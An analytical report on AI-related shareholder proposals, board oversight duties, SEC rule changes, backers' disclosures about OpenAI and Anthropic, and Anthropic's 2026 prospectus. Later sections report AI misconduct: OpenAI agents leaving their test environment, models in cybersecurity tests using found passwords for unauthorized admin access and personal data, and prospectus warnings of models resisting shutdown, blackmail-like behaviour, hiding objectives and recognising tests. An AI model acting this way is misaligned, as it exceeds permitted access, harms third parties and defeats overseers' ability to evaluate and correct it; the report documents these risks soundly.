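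The estimates for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which removes all the ten-vote shares on the assumption that their holders voted with the board. For Meta, *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger corpgov, removes only Mark Zuckerberg's shares. With these shares removed at each company, a sizable minority supported the AI proposals, but every AI proposal in the table would still have failed. Founder control did defeat a proposal to give every voting share at Alphabet one vote. It got 31 percent of the vote, but an estimated 96 percent when the votes of the founders and other insiders are excluded.

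The request about training data from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, has won more support than most AI proposals from progressive investors. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, attributes such results to subjects that also appeal to mainstream investors. More partisan requests get very little support. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, a proposal for a report on censorship in generative AI got 0.69 percent of the vote (Microsoft, 2025).

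Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The fall in 2025 was more serious than the one in 2026, when repeated requests got about as much support as before but new proposals with little support lowered the average. One of the new proposals, for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon, got 0.001 percent.

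These proposals contain little about catastrophic AI risk. Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists 13 subjects, including weapons development, child safety and water use. The list does not include loss of control over a model, or a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A proposal about Microsoft's safeguards against military misuse of its services comes close to the subject of biological weapons, but it concerns what customers do with the technology, not what Microsoft finds when it tests a model.

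### What large investors and their advisers expect

Two large investors were early to set out what they want from boards on AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, published its views on responsible AI in 2023. It expects boards to understand and answer for their companies' use of AI. It also expects companies to explain their AI systems and manage the risks to people as well as to profits. Legal & General, a large British asset manager, wants companies to make a board member or committee responsible for AI, assess its risks and be open about how they use it. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, relies mainly on its general expectation that boards oversee material risks.

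Many investors also buy voting advice from two firms, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Under guidelines in place since 2025, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm. As in most of the cases over mines and aircraft, this happens only after something has gone wrong. ISS judges AI proposals case by case.

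Cavé and colleagues report that the proxy adviser Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that reached a vote in 2023 and 2024. According to GeekWire, Glass Lewis opposed the 2025 human rights proposal at Microsoft, while ISS, another proxy adviser, supported it.

ISS supported 43 percent of all environmental and social proposals in 2024, but only 10 percent in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026, according to Westcott. In 2026 it backed the training-data requests at Alphabet and Meta but opposed the proposals at Alphabet on misinformation and board oversight. This drop in support probably explains part of the fall in votes for AI proposals, though ISS and its clients may both have been reacting to the same political pressure.

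### How many boards say they oversee AI

More companies now tell investors that their directors oversee AI. ISS's corporate-services business found that about 31 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in their 2024 proxy statements, up more than 80 percent from the year before. The accounting firm EY found a faster rise among the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. In 2025, 48 percent of those it examined cited AI risk as part of board oversight, up from 16 percent in 2024, and 40 percent had assigned AI to a board committee, up from 11 percent.

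These counts show that boards have divided up the work, but they don't measure how well boards do it. A company can be counted just for adding "AI" to the list of subjects its audit committee covers.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives directors another reason to document how they supervise AI. In a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure they receive the information they need to monitor the company. Under the test later courts adopted, directors can be personally liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

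Such suits usually fail because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. They have done best when the risk was central to the company's business. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021, a judge allowed similar claims over the Boeing 737 MAX, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle them.

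By the same reasoning, a court could treat model safety as central to a frontier developer's business, which depends entirely on its models. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in mid-2026 that no final Delaware decision had yet applied the *Caremark* duty to a failure of AI governance. A director who wants to limit this legal risk would have the board discuss safety tests regularly and record the discussions in its minutes.

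Those minutes can eventually become public, although the *Caremark* duty does not require a company to publish them or its other internal records. Delaware lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and shareholders in the Boeing case used those records to draft their complaint. In 2025 the state limited most inspections to formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Emails between executives are now harder to obtain, so outsiders depend more on what the board chose to write down.

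### How the route narrowed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the SEC began making it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. Its staff had previously asked whether a proposal raised an issue of broad importance to society, but under new guidance they asked whether the issue was significant to the particular company. AI is plainly significant to frontier developers and their backers, so the change matters less for them than for a restaurant chain.

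In November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder, but if a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff would reply that it did not object, according to Mondaq's *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*. On August 14, 2026, the staff stopped responding altogether (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

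Across all companies, the share of proposals excluded was lower than shareholders had feared, at 22 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with 24 percent in 2025. But shareholders also filed fewer proposals, about 789 compared with 951 the year before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

The change had a much clearer effect at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals, and SEC staff agreed on only five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, including a new one on responsible AI, and none reached a vote. A union-backed group urged shareholders to vote against the directors it held responsible, but those directors still received at least 90 percent of votes. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* finds that exclusions fell disproportionately on new and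 revised proposals. A first request for a report on catastrophic risk would be especially vulnerable to exclusion.

Shareholders can still sue when a company excludes their proposal. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such suits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. Some companies quickly restored the proposals, and judges disagreed about the rest. None of the six suits that Westcott describes concerned AI, and few small shareholders could afford to sue.

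On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, its shareholder proposal rule, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that shareholder proposals should be left to state law and companies' own governing documents. The SEC also wants to give managers more freedom to vote shareholders' proxies on proposals that the company left out of its materials, unless a shareholder opts out. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the change by early December. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*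 (2026).

State law may be stricter than the federal rule, which lets a shareholder with as little as $2,000 of shares make a proposal. Texas lets companies require a shareholder to own $1 million or 3 percent of the shares, and to seek the support of holders of at least 67 percent. Dell added this requirement after its shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026. Small shareholders, such as a congregation of nuns, probably could not afford a $1 million stake.

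The largest asset managers were already withdrawing their support. BlackRock voted for 47 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2021 but about 4 percent in 2024, and Vanguard supported none in the United States that year. In February 2025, SEC staff warned large investors that they could lose the right to use a simpler ownership report if they pressed company management too hard for changes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies in response.

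Proxy advisers face political pressure as well. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on them. Texas requires them to make extra disclosures when, for example, they advise voting against management, and more than a dozen other states have pursued similar laws. Federal courts have blocked Texas, Indiana and Kansas from enforcing their laws against ISS and Glass Lewis, but smaller advisers are still subject to them. The advocacy group As You Sow, which also offers a voting policy, temporarily switched to voting with management on every item at Texas companies.

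No new rule has reduced founders' control. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would only require companies with several classes of shares to publish voting results for each class. Exact figures would then replace estimates like those in the table, but the founders would still win the votes.

### Do proposals change what companies publish?

The best evidence that shareholder proposals lead companies to disclose more about AI comes from proposals that never reached a vote. In 2024 UnitedHealth promised a report on its AI guidelines, safeguards and complaints process, and the investor group SHARE withdrew its proposal. In May the company published a section on how it uses and governs AI, including details of an independent assessment of its program. Comcast and Disney made similar promises to the AFL-CIO. Similarly, Caroline Flammer and two colleagues found in 2021 that companies disclosed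 more about climate risk after shareholders filed proposals on it, especially when the shareholders were large institutions.

Other apparent successes have different explanations. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the vote on Arjuna's misinformation proposal, but it had already promised the White House an annual report in July 2023. Open MIC, a group that worked with Arjuna, said the report made Microsoft more open but did not meet key demands in the proposal. The group and its partners refiled the proposal, and it got a smaller share of the vote.

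Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal on AI oversight. The committee more likely resulted from a shareholder suit over antitrust compliance than from a proposal, because Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee when it settled the suit months earlier. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee as the one case in which a proposal led the company to act.

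The dispute over Microsoft's human rights checks brought out new facts about the misuse of its technology, but journalists found them first. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to surveil Palestinian civilians. Microsoft found supporting evidence and cut off some of the unit's services in September, before the shareholders voted. In June 2026 it published a summary of its review. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the summary omits the method and the specific findings, including whether the surveillance data helped select targets in Gaza. These investors are campaigning for a proposal, so their criticism is not neutral, but an outsider would need the facts they are asking for to judge the review. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the subject again on December 8.

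On this evidence, shareholder proposals can get a company to describe its policies, particularly if it wants to avoid an embarrassing vote. No company is known to have published a dangerous test result or a previously unreported AI failure because shareholders asked. Proponents usually let companies omit confidential information, which could include most of what a developer knows about a model's weaknesses.

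Even when shareholders defeat a proposal, the board has already had to explain in the proxy statement why they should reject it, and SEC rules forbid materially false or misleading statements there. In 2026, for example, Alphabet's board told shareholders that governance based on the company's AI Principles already mitigated the risk from AI-generated misinformation. If internal records showed that the board knew otherwise, the statement could be used against the company.

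## What Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia disclose about frontier developers

While OpenAI and Anthropic were private, neither had to publish audited accounts, so outsiders learned much about their finances from the listed companies that back them. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI but disclosed almost nothing about the safety of OpenAI's models.

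### How backers account for their stakes

What an investor discloses about a developer depends heavily on the accounting method it must use. An investor that has significant influence over a company but does not control it uses the equity method, adding its share of the company's profit or loss to its own. An investor that controls a company must consolidate it, adding all of the company's revenue, costs and debts to its own accounts.

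Investors with less influence follow other rules. If the shares have no market price, the investor can carry them at cost and adjust the value when the company sells similar shares at a new price. If the shares trade on an exchange, the investor generally has to record them at fair value, meaning the market price, every quarter. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. Until they convert, the holder usually records them at an estimated fair value but leaves the gains out of net income.

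The accounting method also affects whether the public learns what the developer pays its backer. Accounting rules treat a company held under the equity method as a related party, and the investor has to disclose material dealings with it. Otherwise, a company generally has to report sales to a single customer only if they reach 10 percent of its revenue. OpenAI provided about 7 percent of Microsoft's revenue, so Microsoft might never have published the $24.1 billion figure if its stake had been smaller.

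### Microsoft's figures on OpenAI

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), filed on July 29, puts the company's stake in OpenAI at about 25 percent. Microsoft has promised OpenAI $13 billion in funding and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June. Microsoft also has rights to use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property in its products. It reports $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, which combines OpenAI's purchases, such as cloud computing, with the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Microsoft does not give the two amounts separately, so readers can't use the figure to determine how much OpenAI spent on computing.

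OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, or about three months of revenue at the year's average rate. Microsoft's future sales depend on OpenAI even more. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. By June total contracted revenue had risen to $678 billion.

Microsoft names OpenAI only once in its 2026 risk factors, as an example of a partnership that might disappoint. It also warns there that unnamed partners supply some of its AI models, buy large amounts of its cloud services and compete with it. Microsoft listed OpenAI and Anthropic among its AI competitors in its 2024 annual report, but in 2026 it referred only to "other emerging competitors", many of them current or potential partners.

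### Estimating OpenAI's losses

In October 2025 journalists used Microsoft's results to estimate OpenAI's losses. Microsoft reported net income of $27.7 billion for the quarter to September, or $30.8 billion without the effect of OpenAI, a difference of $3.1 billion. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was then about 27 percent, so dividing $3.1 billion by 27 percent gives a quarterly loss of about $11.5 billion, the figure in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025).

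That estimate is probably too low, because the $3.1 billion was Microsoft's loss after its tax saving. At the 24 percent tax rate implied by Microsoft's annual figures, its loss before tax was about $4.1 billion. The 27 percent stake also dates from OpenAI's reorganization in late October, after the quarter ended. Microsoft said its stake was 32.5 percent before OpenAI's most recent funding rounds. Dividing $4.1 billion by each percentage gives a quarterly loss for OpenAI of between $12.6 billion and $15 billion.

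Even this range assumes that Microsoft records a fixed percentage of OpenAI's losses, but Microsoft instead uses a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each quarter it calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at their value in the accounts, and records the change as a gain or loss.

A simplified example shows how this can hide a loss. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in net assets and its backer has a claim on a quarter of them, or $10 billion. The developer loses $8 billion but raises $40 billion from new investors, which cuts the backer's share to 20 percent. The backer now has a claim on 20 percent of $72 billion, or $14.4 billion, so it records a gain of $4.4 billion despite the developer's loss.

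Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion for the three months to December 2025, including a $7.6 billion gain from its investment in OpenAI. For the full fiscal year 2026, it recorded a gain of $6.5 billion before tax on the investment, after losses of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Microsoft attributed the gain mainly to OpenAI's reorganization, which reduced Microsoft's percentage stake. A reader who took the equity-method line as a measure of OpenAI's performance would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had become profitable.

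### Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia

Alphabet and Amazon, the main corporate backers of Anthropic, have reported much larger gains. Fortune (2026) reported in April that about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion first-quarter profit came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, primarily Anthropic. Alphabet owned an estimated 14 percent of Anthropic before it committed another $40 billion that month. The New York Times first made the 14 percent figure public in 2025, using court documents it had obtained rather than a securities filing.

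Alphabet's second-quarter investment gains were $99 billion. They accounted for $6.26 of its $9.11 in earnings per share, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the gains came from Anthropic and SpaceX, but it was unclear how much came from each.

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023 through convertible notes, and later converted some of them into preferred stock, a class of shares with priority over common stock. Amazon (2025) reported a gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025. The gain for the first quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Amazon attributed to an Anthropic funding round and the conversion of more notes. For the second quarter, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion in non-operating income, mostly because later funding rounds had raised Anthropic's valuation. It invested another $10 billion in Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock, according to Newsquawk's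 *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

These gains reflect the price new investors paid for Anthropic shares, not the company's profits or losses. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* explains that Amazon has to revalue its stake whenever a major funding round sets a new price. Once a developer's shares trade on an exchange, its backers generally have to value their stakes at the market price instead. If a safety failure then lowered the share price, the loss would appear in the backers' accounts within a quarter.

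Nvidia supplies most of the chips that developers use. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centers with Nvidia's equipment. Two months later, it warned investors in its quarterly report that it might never sign a final agreement. It also disclosed a deal to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon. Nvidia's sales figures provide little information about either developer, because many of its chips reach them through cloud companies and server makers.

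| Backer | Stake | Main accounting method while the developer was private | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 25% of OpenAI | Equity method | $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 |
| Alphabet | An estimated 14% of Anthropic in April 2026, before a further $40 billion commitment | Cost, adjusted when new shares sell at a different price | $99 billion in investment gains in one quarter, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX |
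| Amazon | Preferred stock and convertible notes in Anthropic | Fair value for the notes; adjusted cost for the stock | $53.4 billion in non-operating income in one quarter, mostly from Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Investments announced in OpenAI and Anthropic | Cost, adjusted when new shares sell at a different price | $30 billion announced for OpenAI in February 2026 |

A supplier's filings can also reveal a developer's costs. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on May 20, reportedly disclosed how much Anthropic was paying SpaceX each month for computing. Investors in SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, may therefore have learned the size of one of Anthropic's largest expenses before Anthropic published its own prospectus.

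Amazon has described its agreements with developers in units of electrical power. It announced in its first-quarter results that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts. These figures indicate how much computing the developers expect to need, but not what they will pay.

### Circular financing

Critics of circular deals worry that investors are funding purchases of their own products. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, reported that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend a large share of the investment on the investors' cloud services.

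Microsoft's figures suggest that its own investment in OpenAI is no longer the main source of its sales to the company. Its revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 was about twice what it had invested since 2019. Most of the money must therefore have come from OpenAI's customers or other investors. But some of those investors, such as Amazon and Nvidia, also supply OpenAI, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out how much demand is independent of suppliers' funding.

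A backer can legally sell to a company it has funded, but it could mislead investors if it presented the sales as proof of independent demand without disclosing that it helped pay for them. These arrangements also increase what a backer could lose from a safety failure. If regulators banned a developer's main model, the backer's stake in the developer could lose value just as the developer stopped paying its bills.

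### What the filings leave out about safety

Microsoft writes about AI harm at some length but mostly doesn't say whose models might cause it. In its 2026 risk factors, it warns that poor development practices "by Microsoft or others" could lead to incidents that harm customers or society. It notes that AI agents, which can act on their own, may need human oversight, and warns that governments might restrict advanced models for safety or national security reasons.

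Microsoft goes further than most companies by saying it has "experienced, and expect[s] to continue to experience" cases in which AI it offers has unintended effects or does not comply with its responsible-AI policies. This is more candid than a purely hypothetical warning, and it makes it harder to win a lawsuit claiming that Microsoft described existing problems as hypothetical. But Microsoft gives no example, and investors can't tell whether any of these cases involved an OpenAI model.

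In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment where the company was testing them. Microsoft's annual report, filed at the end of that month, does not mention the incident in its risk factors, its cybersecurity section or its note on legal contingencies. This omission doesn't show that Microsoft thought the incident unimportant, because the risk factors open with the kind of disclaimer Gibson Dunn recommends, which presents past events only as examples.

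The risk factors also do not mention OpenAI's safety framework, the results of its safety tests or any right Microsoft has to learn about them. Microsoft says it requires outside service providers to notify it of "cyber events", but does not say whether this requirement applies to OpenAI or covers a model that misbehaves without a security breach. The two companies said in announcing their new agreement in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights would extend to models more advanced than today's, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but did not explain what the guardrails were.

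Microsoft may know much more than it publishes. OpenAI and Microsoft have had a joint safety board that reviewed major models before release. The board became widely known in 2024, when a former OpenAI employee told The New York Times that, more than a year earlier, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

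### Why so little appears

Microsoft discloses little about OpenAI partly because Microsoft is so large. SEC rules require a company to publish summarized accounts for an equity-method investment that exceeds 10 percent on a test of its size relative to the company, and full accounts at 20 percent. One such test compares the company's share of the investment's profit or loss with its own income. Microsoft's gain on OpenAI equaled about 4 percent of its pre-tax income in fiscal 2026, and its loss the year before was about the same size. A safety problem that threatened OpenAI's survival might therefore be material to Microsoft, but a near miss with no financial effect almost certainly would not be.

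This explanation is less convincing for Alphabet and Amazon, because the more a backer's profits depend on a developer, the harder it is to argue that the developer's risks are immaterial. Investment gains, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, provided more than two-thirds of Alphabet's earnings per share in one quarter. Alphabet could argue that these gains are unrealized and a poor guide to its main business, but investors could still reasonably want to know what might reverse them, including a serious failure of Anthropic's models.

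Contracts between backers and developers usually restrict what either side can publish. A company must file certain important contracts with the SEC, but it must file an ordinary commercial agreement only if its business substantially depends on that agreement. Microsoft says it could continue its research and product development without relying heavily on any one agreement with another company. Even when a company files a contract, it can black out immaterial terms that it treats as confidential.

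Securities law also does not generally require a backer to report on a company it does not control. Form 8-K covers events at the company that files it. The form's item on cyberattacks is a partial exception, because it covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns. Microsoft would have to report a material break-in to its cloud by an OpenAI agent, but would probably have nothing to file if the agent broke into someone else's network.

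### When a backer could be liable

A backer is most clearly liable for its own false statements. If Microsoft told investors that every OpenAI model it sold had passed a safety test, and executives knew that one had failed, ordinary fraud rules would apply. Investors would still have to show that the claim was material to Microsoft and not just to OpenAI.

It is harder to hold a backer responsible for what a developer says. *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) concerned an investment fund whose prospectuses suggested that it would discourage a harmful form of rapid trading. The firm that managed the fund had allegedly let some clients trade that way in secret. Shareholders in the firm's parent company sued the firm for helping to write the prospectuses. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. It held that only the "maker" of a statement can be liable for it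 under Rule 10b-5(b), and that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the firm to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech for someone else to deliver.

Under *Janus*, Microsoft would not be the maker of OpenAI's safety report even if its engineers wrote part of it. But the Supreme Court limited *Janus* in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors that a client had $10 million in "confirmed assets". He knew the client had recently valued its total assets at less than $400,000. His boss supplied the text, so Lorenzo was not its maker. The Court held, six votes to two, that he could still be liable under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, because he knowingly spread a false statement to deceive investors.

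A backer could be liable on the same basis if it repeated a developer's safety claim to investors knowing it was false, but not if it repeated the claim in good faith. The SEC can also sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to another person's fraud. A 1994 Supreme Court decision bars private investors from bringing such suits.

Section 20(a) of the 1934 Act also makes a person who controls a violator liable along with it, unless the controlling person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether by votes, contract or other means. Investors must prove that the controlled company broke the law. Some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, also require them to show that the controlling person took part in the wrongdoing, but the appeals court for the western states,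 where Microsoft and OpenAI are based, does not.

### Applying the tests to Microsoft and OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI falsely claimed that a model had passed a safety test.

| Basis for a claim | What investors would have to show about Microsoft | How strong the claim looks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own statement | It made a specific false or misleading claim, and knew or was reckless about the truth | Strong if Microsoft adopted the claim as its own and had seen the test results |
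| Spreading OpenAI's statement | It knowingly passed on the false claim to deceive investors | Possible, but only with evidence of what Microsoft knew |
| Control of OpenAI | It could direct OpenAI's management and policies | Weak on the public evidence |

There is substantial evidence that Microsoft does not control OpenAI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI but does not consolidate it in its financial statements. After OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, a nonprofit foundation had the power to appoint the company's directors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the announcement. Microsoft also discloses that it has "limited ability to control or influence" its partners, which warns investors and gives Microsoft a defense.

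Investors could reply that Microsoft has had unusual power over OpenAI through contracts and money. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and any employees who followed him helped force his return within days. It then held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. A court would look at the actual relationship and would not have to accept Microsoft's accounting as proof. But influence during a crisis does not by itself show that Microsoft can decide what OpenAI publishes about its models. A control claim against Amazon or Alphabet over Anthropic would probably be even weaker, because Amazon's preferred stock is non-voting and the 2025 court documents showed that Google had no voting rights or board seat at Anthropic.

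Appeals courts in New York and the western states have held that investors who bought shares in only one company generally cannot bring a Rule 10b-5 claim over what another company said about itself. Someone who bought Microsoft shares because of OpenAI's safety claims would therefore probably have no case against OpenAI, and would have one against Microsoft only if Microsoft had also deceived investors.

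## The registration statements of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 two companies that train frontier models published their own registration statements, so outsiders no longer had to rely on the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon and other backers. SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, filed publicly on May 20 and listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed on October 26 and began trading on November 19. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that almost never appears in ordinary annual reports. OpenAI has started the same process but does not appear to have published a filing by early December.

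### From confidential draft to first trade

A company that plans to go public usually submits a draft Form S-1 to the SEC confidentially. It can announce the submission only in a short notice. Anthropic published such a notice on June 1, saying that the draft gave it the option to go public after the SEC finished its review. SEC staff comment on the draft, as they do on annual reports, and the company revises it, often more than once. Claiming that the SEC has approved a prospectus is a crime.

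The company must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before its executives begin the roadshow, a series of meetings to pitch the shares to large investors. It then files amendments to fill in what the first version left blank, mainly the number of shares and the price. Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced its public filing that nobody may sell the shares or accept an offer for them until the registration statement becomes effective. Section 11 liability applies to the text as it stands at that moment.

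Anthropic moved about as fast as the rules allow. It amended its filing on November 2 and set a price range on November 10, 15 days after filing publicly. At that point it hoped to raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. It sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) calculates from the final prospectus that a private sale to seven technology companies and an option for the underwriters to buy extra shares brought the total to nearly $120 billion.

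OpenAI had reportedly submitted its own confidential draft by June. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on OpenAI's offering documents.

The SEC releases its staff's comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement becomes effective, so the letters about Anthropic could not appear before mid-December. They should show whether the staff challenged any of Anthropic's claims about safety, as it did with Phunware's claims about its AI platform.

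### How the text changed

Reuters reporters read an unpublished version of Anthropic's prospectus in late September and found that risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in its main body (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the public version a month later, the Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section's share of the document had fallen slightly, from about 31 to 28 percent.

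By September, Anthropic's registration statement contained the strongest warnings, which covered existential risk, models that might "resist shutdown", and behavior "resembling blackmail". Anthropic kept all three in the public filing. The June draft may have been worded differently.

The November amendment added third-quarter results to the first public version. The cover changed very little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a plan to create a special class of voting shares for employees when the offering was completed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) moved this to immediately before completion, so that employees would have their votes by the time the public owned shares.

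### The dangers Anthropic described

Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares them with the risk factors in other technology companies' offerings, which ran to 15,600 words for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Since Quantinuum's were also long, much of the length probably reflects how lawyers now write prospectuses.

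Anthropic says the risk to humanity would be greatest if people misused or weaponized advanced AI, or if such systems could replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Its examples of misuse include malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and it says misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It warns that more autonomous models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says its business could suffer even if a rival's model caused the harm, because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against AI and lead to sweeping regulation.

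The most informative warnings concern Anthropic's dependence on its own models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model, meaning one whose behavior departs from what its developers intend, could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in the company's systems or in the training of later models. Anthropic could therefore end up relying on a flawed model to find the flaws in the next one.

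Anthropic also admits that its tests may become less reliable. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In the September draft it added that models sometimes recognize when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Some abilities may become apparent only after release. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up with the work that models do on their own.

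If a model behaves well partly because it detects the test, a good result is weaker evidence for any frontier developer's safety claims than it looks. Anthropic sells its products to businesses partly on their safety, so it had a commercial reason to leave this out.

A few of the warnings concern events that had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

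Anthropic warns that the claims from a catastrophic AI accident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company would then have to pay the remaining claims itself, and victims would bear whatever it could not pay. The warning matters as much to people who might be harmed as to investors, who may read it as a warning about bankruptcy.

The political risks come mostly from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.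 A prospectus can therefore present a safety policy as a business risk, which an investor who cared only about profit could take as a reason for the company to drop the policy.

Anthropic also disclosed commercial pressure to keep releasing models, telling investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear financial returns. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on that work in the September draft, but it had said separately that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July.

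Many of these warnings explain how the harm would occur, which puts them well above boilerplate by the standard that Jaworski and Sutton applied to British annual reports. They are weaker on controls. Anthropic describes a process for reviewing each model, but the warnings that reporters have quoted contain no test scores, failure rates or thresholds that a reader could compare with next year's filing.

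### A resignation, and concern among staff

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", Semafor reported. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who still worked there, put the probability that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. The State of AI, a newsletter, described this as a problem for Anthropic's lawyers, because if the company played down the danger in its prospectus, one of its own senior safety researchers would be publicly contradicting it.

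In its October filing, Anthropic briefly acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". The phrase may predate Coxon's resignation, since the SEC received a draft in June. Some people at the company think extinction is a real possibility, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

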